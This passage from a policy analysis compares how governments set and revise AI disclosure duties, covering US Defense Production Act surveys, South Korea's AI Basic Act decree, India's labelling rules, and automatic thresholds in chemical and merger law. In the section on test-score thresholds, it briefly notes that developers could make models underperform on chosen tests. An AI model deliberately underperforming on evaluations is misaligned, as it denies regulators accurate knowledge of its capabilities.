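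OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. A company could reasonably want both limits, since standard questions take less work to answer and a limit on use would stop officials from passing safety reports to, say, a department considering an antitrust case.

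But standard questions would have removed most of the rule's flexibility. BIS would have had to revise the standard set before it could ask about a new kind of incident, and if revisions were slow, the rule would have become outdated just as a statute can. A standard set plus a few open questions in each round might have been a better compromise. The order was revoked before BIS had answered the comments, so BIS never had to choose.

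### Whether the Act could support continuous monitoring

Critics objected to the reporting duties almost as soon as Biden signed the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposed rule that the Act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in normal times for purposes with no direct connection to defense production. Several prominent Republicans also called the order's use of the Act unlawful.

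The objection has some historical support. The government has mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys, each ending in a report on the state of an industry. BIS instead wanted to collect information indefinitely, for purposes that could change as AI improved. President George H. W. Bush had also raised concerns about the power after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, saying that peacetime surveys of this kind would intrude on the lives of people who own or work in businesses.

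Bullock answered that the text of the law is broad and clear. Section 705 does not require an emergency or an end to a survey, and the definition of national defense covers many civilian activities. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for purposes that had little to do with weapons, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis and stopping Chinese companies from buying stakes in American chipmakers. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

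The argument from the Act's text is stronger than the examples. The gas orders show how broadly "national defense" can be read, but directing a supplier to deliver gas is very different from making a company report every quarter. The Congressional Research Service points out that reviews of foreign purchases run separately from the rest of the Act, which makes them an even weaker precedent. The 1994 survey shows that AI is a proper subject for section 705, but it was a single study.

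Section 705 also requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that lets officials ask about almost anything. Critics could use this argument, which Bullock does not discuss. BIS could probably have solved the problem by defining the scope of each round of questions in advance, or by accepting some of what OpenAI asked for.

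Some questions were more closely tied to defense than others. BIS explained that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack. Industrial base surveys have always had a similar purpose. BIS also wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists develop biological weapons, reasoning that the defense industry had to prepare for hostile uses of AI. That question is less closely tied to defense, so a developer that wanted to sue would have done best to challenge it first, citing recent Supreme Court decisions that limit agencies' power.

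No developer sued. Bullock had expected this, since he thought only a company with reporting duties could bring a case and none seemed interested. The legal question is therefore still open, and a future president who revived the duties might face companies less willing to cooperate.

Wide use of the Act can also be an argument for restricting it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning it into a general tool for managing the economy. Bullock and Grabow largely agree on how presidents have used the Act, but Bullock asked whether the reporting rule was legal under the existing text, while Grabow's criticism is a reason for Congress to change that text.

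### Why the duties did not last

In the same article, which he last edited on 30 October 2024, Bullock predicted that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration decided to scrap the rule. Trump won the presidential election six days later and revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The exception in Bullock's forecast came true, and he deserves some credit for including it. But he treated it as a side issue, even though the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. He also thought BIS would probably adopt an amended rule soon, but it did not. He was wrong to judge how long the duties would last mainly by the risk of a lawsuit. Because the duties came from an executive order rather than an act of Congress, the next president could revoke them without Congress.

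In 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review in which developers can give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The order gives the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The details of the administration's framework were still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it. A voluntary arrangement can change faster than a rule because officials and companies only have to agree. But a company can also leave the arrangement or withhold information, and section 705 exists to address those problems.

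The administration has been willing to use the Act for other purposes. Trump used it in April 2026 to support several energy projects, and the Pentagon had threatened in February to use it against Anthropic, though not to obtain reports. The administration therefore seems to have left AI reporting voluntary because it prefers that policy, not because it doubts the statute.

### A power that keeps expiring

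Most of the Act's powers, including section 705, have a sunset clause, so they expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or one every 17 months on average. Some renewals lasted five years and others about one year.

Congress let the Act's powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, and again from October to November 2025, during a government shutdown. Renewals since then have been short. In August 2026 the powers were due to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a temporary spending law, moved that date by only 72 days, to 11 December. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported that the House cleared the spending bill on 1 September.

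Congress had not agreed on a further extension by early December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers were discussing another temporary spending law that would last until February or March. On 6 December, five days before the deadline, KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) still described funding as unresolved. Even if Congress funds the government in time, the Act's powers will lapse unless lawmakers also renew them, as they did in September.

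The effect of a lapse on section 705 is not entirely clear. Its text gives the President the power for two years after the Act ends, but the U.S. Code also lists it among the sections that the sunset clause terminates. The government could argue that surveys can continue for those two years. A company could reply that the two-year extension ends with the section that contains it. A company that ignored a survey before the lapse could still be prosecuted, because the Act allows prosecution for earlier violations.

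A lapse in the power is manageable for a one-off survey, since BIS can send it when the power is in force and not about to expire. Lapses are harder to manage with regular reporting. Under the proposed rule, companies would have had to send notices on 15 October 2025, during the last lapse. The January 2027 notices would be due five weeks after the current expiry date. A developer that did not want to report could have used either date to stall.

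### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), a bill in the House of Representatives, would renew the powers until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

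The bill would leave the core of section 705 alone. The Congressional Research Service describes these changes to the information power:

- The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The maximum fine for leaking confidential answers would rise by the same amount.
- The President could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information that could cause someone substantial harm or embarrassment if it became public.

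The higher fine would still be a tenth of what New York can seek for a first violation. The limit on personal information might affect a few AI questions. For example, BIS could still ask how many employees can access a model's weights, but it might not be able to ask for the results of their background checks.

The bill would also let the President put government orders first only after declaring an emergency or disaster, or during a public health emergency. It would not add this limit to the power to collect information under section 705, and that difference would help the government answer the claim that section 705 is only for emergencies. The bill would create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defense, but it would not require developers to report anything to the subcommittee.

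### The survey power today

The government still uses section 705. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 companies on the cost and delay of getting approval for 3D-printed parts, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). BIS does not appear to have sent AI developers another compulsory survey since January 2024.

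The government could run a second AI survey without a new law or rule, as long as the Act is in force. The first took 88 days from the President's instruction, and a second might take less time because BIS has already written one set of questions. BIS could also choose a different threshold. The Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations in 2026 would have fallen below the proposed rule's threshold, but a survey could include them because section 705 does not mention training compute.

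## Rules set by government decree in South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large models to manage the risks and report the results to the government. The Act leaves the size threshold to a decree, which the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly. India has no AI statute of this kind, but in February 2026 its government used an internet law from 2000 to make online platforms label AI-generated content.

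### What South Korea's Act leaves to the decree

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. Both the Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The law firm Baker Botts describes a hierarchy of rules under the Act:

- The Act states the duties.
- The Enforcement Decree, which the President issues, sets numbers, criteria and exceptions.
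- Notices from the Minister of Science and ICT set procedures and deadlines.
- Guidelines offer methods and examples.

Article 32 of the Act applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold "set by Presidential Decree", in the translation by the legal directory Chambers. The decree puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in California and New York. (Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as a number of operations per second, which would be a speed and not a total.)

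Legislators had asked the government for a compute threshold, but the decree also narrows the duty with two other conditions. According to DLA Piper's summary, the system must use cutting-edge technology and pose risks that could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights. A developer with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP could still argue that the duty does not apply because its technology is no longer cutting-edge.

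Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January that the criteria would cover only a very limited set of advanced models. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude suggests that the set is smaller than many people assumed. If the government lowered the threshold to 10^25, Claude models above it would be covered only if they also met the other two conditions. Those that advanced the state of the art probably would meet them, but the government would have to show this for each model.

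A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a way to respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the Minister, according to the law school website of NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The Minister's notice sets the timing. The 2025 draft gave developers seven days to report after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The Minister can therefore shorten a reporting deadline without amending the decree or the Act.

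The decree also sets out how companies must label AI-generated content and when they are exempt. It determines which foreign companies need a representative in Korea, for example those with at least a million daily Korean users. The Act has a separate category, "high-impact AI", for systems used in areas such as healthcare, hiring and energy supply. A decree can add areas to that list if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

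South Korea's constitution allows decrees only on matters that a law has delegated within a specific scope. The government could use a decree to bring more developers under Article 32, but it probably could not make them publish their risk reports, because the Act only requires them to send the results to the Minister.

### Who has to approve a change

To amend the decree, the government normally takes these steps:

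1. The science ministry drafts the change and consults other ministries.
2. It publishes the draft for public comment, usually for at least 40 days.
3. A government committee reviews any new regulatory burden. It has 45 days and can take another 15.
4. The Ministry of Government Legislation checks that the text is lawful and consistent with other rules.
5. The State Council, which is South Korea's cabinet, deliberates on the decree. The President then signs it and the government publishes it in the official gazette.

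A decree that imposes duties on companies should normally take effect at least 30 days after it is published, although the government can shorten this period in urgent cases.

South Korea's National Assembly can tell the government that a decree departs from the Act, but it cannot veto the decree. The government must respond, and it may refuse to change the decree if it gives reasons. If legislators still object, they can amend the Act.

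The first decree took effect 136 days after its earliest public draft. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the science ministry presented that draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, a body under the President, on 8 September 2025. The public could comment from 12 November to 22 December. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry announced two days after comments closed that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. The government promulgated the final text on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day.

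One day is very short notice for a final text, though companies had known roughly what was coming for ten weeks. The two days are harder to defend, because the ministry can hardly have given the late comments much thought, even if it read comments as they arrived.

A new compute threshold could be set about as quickly. The ministry would first need some weeks or months to agree on a number. If it then published a draft on 1 February 2027, comments would close around 13 March. If the regulatory committee worked at the same time and the cabinet approved the change in early April, it could apply in early or mid-May, after the usual 30 days. A ministerial notice doesn't need cabinet approval and normally requires only 20 days of public notice, so the Minister could probably change an incident-reporting deadline in about two months.

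### Duties without fines

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, reports that civil society groups called the draft decree's regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm Korean competitiveness. Critics also thought the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow.

The American trade group CCIA (2025) wanted the transparency duties to fall on companies that deploy AI, not on developers. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called on legislators to remove the Act's labelling duty, arguing that labels are technically fragile and give people a false sense of security. It also objected to using training compute to decide which systems need oversight. The ministry could not have granted ITIF's requests by decree, because the labelling duty and the use of compute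 are both in the Act.

South Korea's science ministry (MSIT) rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly. It had already announced a grace period of at least one year for administrative fines, so the earliest date for a fine is 22 January 2027. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry planned to use companies' feedback from this period when it revised its notices and guidelines.

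The ministry made this significant concession without asking legislators to change the date the Act took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is very little for a large developer. If a developer fails to submit its risk results, the Minister can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys, according to DLA Piper.

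### Changes made and proposed since January 2026

The government revised the decree within six months to match amendments to the Act, not to tighten the rules for large models. Legislators had amended the Act on 31 December 2025, before it took effect, and the government had to update the decree by 21 July. Asia Business Daily covered what appears to be the draft on 21 May. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the final version on 14 July. The revised decree took effect a week later.

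The whole process took about two months, but the revision mostly offered benefits. NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) lists a scheme to certify AI products for preferential treatment in public procurement, criteria for setting up AI research institutes, and support for vulnerable groups. Lowering the compute threshold would attract more opposition, and no statutory deadline would speed it up.

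Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A bill from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, a power similar to the European Commission's over individual models. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies define in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do.

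Some of the bills would loosen the rules. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the People Power Party, proposed that developers add a machine-readable mark and that companies offering a service to the public add a visible label. That would partly address CCIA's objection.

The ministry is preparing changes of its own. 이 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that it set up a 50-member study group in late March and that a smaller group began drafting provisions in September. The ministry planned to pursue reforms in the fourth quarter. Where members disagree sharply, the drafters may write two or more versions of the same article. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that on 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee settled on a general policy of amending the AI Basic Act and other existing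 laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security.

One amendment to the Act, passed in October, creates a duty to share training data from government-funded projects through a public platform (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*). This will help Korean developers, but officials will learn little from it about the risks of frontier models.

New legislation makes sense for designating models or regulating agents, because the current Act gives the government little basis to do either by decree. The government could lower the compute threshold by decree while these bills are pending, but the proposals reported so far do not suggest that it plans to.

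### How India made labels compulsory

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries" from liability for what their users post. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person, including social networks. To keep this protection, a company has to exercise due diligence and follow guidelines that the central government sets.

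India's government wrote detailed guidelines in its IT Rules of 2021, and it can amend those rules to impose a new duty on every large platform in the country. A platform that ignores the duty may lose its protection in court. Because it hosts so many posts, that could cost it far more than a fixed fine.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a draft amendment on AI-generated content on 22 October 2025. It gave the public 15 days to comment, then extended the deadline by a week to 13 November. It issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 under section 87 of the 2000 Act, which Chambers identifies as the source of its power. The rules took effect on 20 February, 121 days after the draft was published, and companies had ten days to prepare for the final text.

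India's final rules require platforms that offer tools for creating or spreading synthetic content to label it prominently, according to a summary by the Indian industry body DSCI, *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). The platforms must also attach provenance information, such as metadata that identifies the tool. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

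| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Prominent, with no minimum size |
| Content covered | Anything artificially made or altered that reasonably appears authentic | Realistic images, video and audio of people or events, with routine editing exempt |
| Removing unlawful content after an official order | No change to the 36-hour limit | Three hours |
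| Removing intimate images and similar content after a complaint | No change to the 24-hour limit | Two hours |
| Resolving other user complaints | No change to the 15-day limit | Seven days |

The ministry made the labelling duty easier to meet. As companies had pointed out, a label covering a tenth of every image would have annoyed users and ruined some pictures. The narrower definition also exempted people who only crop a photo or clean up a recording.

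But the ministry also added much shorter deadlines for removing content, including a three-hour limit, that were not in the draft. These deadlines apply to all content, not just AI-generated posts, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). Platforms had three weeks to comment on the labelling rules but no chance to comment on the three-hour limit before it was final. They then had ten days to find enough staff to review orders at any hour.

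The speed may also have caused mistakes. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, the ministry published a correction. The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) shows that the rules had cited only India's code of criminal procedure where they should also have cited the penal code.

### Whether the Indian rules go beyond the Act

Parliament did not vote on the labelling duty. The 2000 Act requires the government to lay new rules before both Houses for 30 days of their sessions, but the rules apply in the meantime, and Parliament can change or cancel them only if both Houses agree. A government with a majority in the lower house can usually block this. The Act does not require public consultation. A 2014 government policy recommends at least 30 days of consultation, but the ministry allowed only 22, including the extension.

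India's government argues that it used powers it already had. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reports that the amendments clarify that "information" used for unlawful acts includes synthetic content. This argument works well for a social network that hosts a deepfake, since the network is clearly an intermediary and the deepfake is clearly information.

The legal case for requiring labels is weaker when a company's own AI tool generates the image. The company could argue that it is making something for the user, not storing or sending information on the user's behalf, so rules for intermediaries cannot require it to add labels. The government could reply that the user gives the instructions and the tool carries them out. If the company won, it would not have to add labels, but it might also lose the Act's protection from liability, so it may prefer not to raise the argument.

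The three-hour limit probably has a firmer basis in the statute, even though the ministry did not consult on it. The Act already withdraws protection from an intermediary that fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after an official notice, and the government can say it has only defined that word. A platform would do better to argue that three hours is unreasonable. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* notes that platforms must also do more to detect harmful content themselves, and a company that has to decide quickly will be tempted to delete lawful posts.

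Indian courts have struck down changes to these rules before. In 2023 the government amended them to let an official unit label online statements about the government's work as false or misleading. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations sued, and in September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down the amendment, partly because it went beyond the 2000 Act. The case took almost 18 months, more than four times as long as the ministry took to draft the labelling duty and bring it into force.

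## Thresholds and dates that change automatically

The European, American and Korean powers all need an official to decide on each change. A legislature can avoid this by writing an event or a formula into the statute, so that the duty changes when the event occurs or the formula gives a new number. Somebody still has to cause the event or calculate the number, but nobody has to draft a rule or vote. The EU, California, New York and South Korea do not adjust their compute thresholds this way, so the best working examples come from laws on chemicals and company mergers.

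### Chemicals that join a reporting list each January

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public US register in which industrial sites report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. In December 2019 Congress used a defense law to add a first group of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and to set up automatic additions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the register. The EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2026) lists the events that add a chemical from the following 1 January:

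- The agency finalises a toxicity value for it, which is an official estimate of how harmful it is.
- The agency makes a rule that treats some use of it as a "significant new use".
- The agency adds it to the substances that an existing rule of that kind covers.
- The agency lists a chemical under such a rule as active in US commerce.

In 2025, for example, the EPA finalised an assessment of a chemical called PFHxS and its salts. The register already included most of them, but one missing sodium salt was added automatically on 1 January 2026. The agency updated its published regulations eight weeks later, without inviting comments, because it had "no discretion as to the outcome". The first reports on the salt are due on 1 July 2027.

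The EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI* lists seven automatic additions for 2024, nine for 2025 and one for 2026. The EPA says these brought the number of PFAS on the register to 206. Toxicity values triggered 15 of the 17 additions. Five of the nine chemicals added for 2025 were forms of the same substance, so the mechanism was a little less productive than the count suggests.

The agency can also add chemicals by ordinary rulemaking, which is slower but can cover more at once. In October 2024 it proposed adding 16 individual PFAS and 15 categories containing more than 100 others. Its website still listed this as a proposal in late February 2026, by which time the automatic route had added ten chemicals.

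The EPA must list a chemical after a trigger, but it controls most of the triggers, so officials who wanted fewer additions could finalise fewer toxicity values. The drop from nine additions to one is not enough to show that they did this, because the numbers are small and assessments take years.

Companies can also delay a listing by claiming that a chemical's identity is a trade secret, because the agency has to review the claim first. CleanLink's *9 PFAS Added to Toxics Release Inventory* describes a chemical that qualified in 2019 but joined the list only in 2025, because its identity was confidential until May 2024. AI developers would probably make similar claims if a law listed models automatically.

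Even a simple trigger can need interpretation. Congress did not specify which toxicity values count, so the EPA proposed a list. In January 2025, the EPA also proposed clarifying that suppliers must tell customers about a newly listed chemical from 1 January, even if the published regulations do not mention it yet.

### Merger thresholds that follow the economy

US companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. The law adjusts the size thresholds every year by a formula:

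new threshold = original threshold × (latest year's gross national product ÷ gross national product in the year to September 2003)

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the main threshold, originally $50 million, at $133.9 million. The threshold changes in line with gross national product, the value of everything a country's residents produce. GNP had therefore grown to about 2.68 times its base-year level, before adjusting for inflation. The FTC published the figure on 16 January 2026, and it took effect on 17 February.

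The previous threshold was $126.4 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), so a $130 million deal that might have needed notification in early February no longer did in March. The law firm adds that the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions. The formula therefore usually loosens the law in dollar terms, which stops economic growth and inflation from gradually extending the notification requirement to smaller deals.

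The size of an automatic adjustment depends heavily on the index used. The FTC's notice also adjusts the fees that merging companies pay, using national output for the deal size at which each fee applies and consumer prices for the fee itself. Since Congress set the current scale, the deal size at which the top fee begins has risen 17%, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion, but the fee has risen only 9%, to $2.46 million.

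The formula works well because government statisticians calculate national output for other purposes, and no merging company can noticeably change it. But the formula affects only which companies have to notify. To change what they disclose on the notification form, the FTC had to go through ordinary rulemaking.

A legislature could easily apply the same formula to the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. The formula would be useless for a training compute threshold, because the latest adjustment reflected growth of about 6% in the US economy, while the compute used in the largest training runs roughly quadruples each year.

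### The trigger that the EU proposed and dropped

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an automatic trigger for part of the AI Act. It covered the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, but not the rules for frontier models. The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. But according to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would help companies comply.

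The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have linked the start of the duties to the arrival of this support:

1. The Commission would decide that adequate support was available, which could include standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
2. The duties would begin six months later for the listed uses and 12 months later for products.
3. If the Commission decided too late or not at all, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

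If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the duties would have begun on 1 September 2027 for a hiring system and 1 March 2028 for a medical device. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the duties began for the hiring system, because the final date would have come before the six months ended.

This was less automatic than the PFAS list. The Commission would have triggered the duties by judging its own and the standards bodies' work to be "adequate", a word that leaves plenty of room for argument. Companies also help to write the standards, so some of those that wanted more time could have slowed the work on which the Commission's decision depended.

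Businesses disagreed about linking the dates to standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small firms, thought the link was necessary. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The technology trade group CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates.

The Council chose fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did the same five days later. The full Parliament then agreed by 569 votes to 45. Its reason, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, was "predictability and legal certainty". This is a fair argument, because the Commission's plan might have given a company only six months' notice before its duties began.

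The fixed dates are the same as the final dates in the Commission's proposal, so legislators gave up only the possibility of an earlier start. They probably lost little, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission could have relied on guidelines alone to start earlier, but companies would have had good reason to complain.

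The disadvantage is that the EU will need another law to move the dates if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

The official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament voted for the new law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms the June vote. The Parliament's timeline, which says the EU adopted the law on 29 May, is therefore wrong, and the date may be a slip for 29 June. The law is dated 8 July, when the two institutions signed it.

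It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the Commission proposed it and six days before the first duties would have begun.

### A threshold that follows the largest training run

A compute threshold could also rise automatically if it were set relative to the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. By contrast, the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would grow from about two in April 2025 to a median of 81 by the end of 2028.

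The yearly number stays steady because the forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small models in roughly the same way. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of the training compute in the data. If that pattern continues, the threshold rises along with the compute used to train the models it is meant to cover. But the data include only notable models, so the forecast may be too low, especially for models far below the frontier.

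Suppose a law adopts this rule and the largest run is 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, roughly Sacks's figure for the leading models. If the largest run then quadruples each year, the threshold moves as follows.

| 1 January | Largest run (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Is a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Yes |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | No |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | No |

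The law would need to specify whether disclosure duties for a model released in 2027 end in 2028. Ending them would make sense if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, but less so if millions of people still use the older model.

A more serious problem is that the regulator may not know the size of the largest run. Suppose it estimates 10^27 from a model's test scores and is wrong by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch AI's estimates of this kind. The true figure could be about 4.5 × 10^26 or 2.2 × 10^27, so the correct threshold, a tenth of that, could be 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 could not tell whether the law would cover it, because that would depend on the undisclosed size of a competitor's run.

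The government could require every developer above a fixed minimum to report its compute confidentially, and then publish only the threshold. But anyone could multiply the threshold by ten to find the leader's figure. Rounding the threshold would hide that figure a little, but would make the threshold less accurate. The leading developer could also influence its rivals' duties somewhat, since reporting a larger run would raise the threshold for everyone.

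The rule also fails when smaller models become dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in January 2027 is the first that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year. By January 2028, a developer could build such a model with about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, below that year's threshold. A year later, it would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would be more than 14 times that amount. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover both models.

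In 2027 the relative rule would also miss the advanced Claude models that SB 53 misses now, and by 2029 it would miss many larger ones.

Whether this matters depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act's systemic-risk category is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a relative threshold suits it fairly well. SB 53 is aimed more at catastrophes, and a model that can help cause one does not become safer when someone else trains a larger model. A legislature worried about both could use a fixed threshold for basic reports and a relative one for the most expensive duties.

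### Test scores and company spending

Thresholds based on test scores would work better for efficient small models. A law could cover any model that does at least as well on a set of tests as the best model of a year earlier, so the standard would rise without a new decision. But scores come too late to give the regulator early warning. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run it with too little computing power to show what it can do.

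An official would still have to replace the tests once models reached the top scores, a decision the formula was supposed to avoid. General tests could also miss a specialised biology model that is poor at everything else.

Another option is to cover every company that spends more than a set amount on AI each year, and all its models. This would include small models and internal ones like the research model in the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors already check large companies' accounts, so spending should be easier to verify than compute, although a company such as Google could spread its AI costs across many budgets.

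The legislature would still have to choose an index. A threshold of $1 billion that grew by 6% a year would reach about $1.12 billion after two years. A developer that spent $300 million and doubled its spending each year would be spending $1.2 billion by then, so the law would soon cover companies that were once far below the threshold. Tying the threshold to the biggest spender would avoid this, but one company's investment plans would then affect other developers' duties.

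A spending threshold would also miss a small group that cheaply adapts a powerful open model for a dangerous purpose. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that group would cover thousands of harmless businesses, so letting an official designate the model individually would be better.

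## How long comparable changes have taken

Officials spend most of the time needed to change a disclosure rule on choosing, drafting and revising. Comment and objection periods take much less time. Governments have seldom used their powers over AI disclosure, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The table divides the delay in four cases into the three stages.

| Case | Deciding and drafting | Formal procedure | Time to comply | Total |
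|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act on platform data | 18 months | 12 months | None | 30 months |
| US merger-notification form | At least 6 months | 15 months | 4 months | At least 25 months |
| US reporting threshold for investment managers | Never completed | None | None | No change in 51 years |
| US rule on AI chip exports | About 18 months | 3 days | None for new exports, 90 days for some data centres | About 18 months |

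### Researchers' access to platform data

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. They could not use this right until the European Commission had written a delegated act on how requests would work. The law required the Commission to adopt one but set no deadline, much like the AI Act's provision on the compute threshold. Both laws also give Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, extendable by another three. These similarities make the delegated act on data access the closest European comparison for a new compute threshold.

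Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation on data access under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission first asked for views on the act from 25 April to 31 May 2023, published a draft on 29 October 2024, and took comments on the draft for four weeks. The draft came 17 months after the first consultation closed. The Commission adopted the act on 2 July 2025, about eight months after publishing the draft, according to its *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025) reports that neither Parliament nor the Council objected, and that researchers could apply for data from 29 October 2025.

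The two consultations and the wait after adoption account for about six of the 30 months. The Commission spent most of the other 24 on its own work. The rest of the Digital Services Act had applied in full since February 2024, so researchers waited more than 20 months for a right that legislators had already given them. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) calls the delegated act the last missing piece and notes that the Commission published it just before a 1 August deadline in trade talks between the EU and the United States, where many of the platforms are based. A lower compute threshold would raise the same trade difficulty, since it would also affect American companies.

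A new compute threshold would probably take less time than the act on data access, because a threshold is one number, while that act had to set up a system for vetting researchers and protecting data. At that act's pace, a change begun in January 2027 would apply in July 2029. Another delegated act under the same law, on independent audits of platforms, took about nine and a half months from its draft in May 2023 to its entry into force in February 2024. The realistic calendar for the AI Act given earlier allows only seven months between those two stages, so it may be slightly optimistic.

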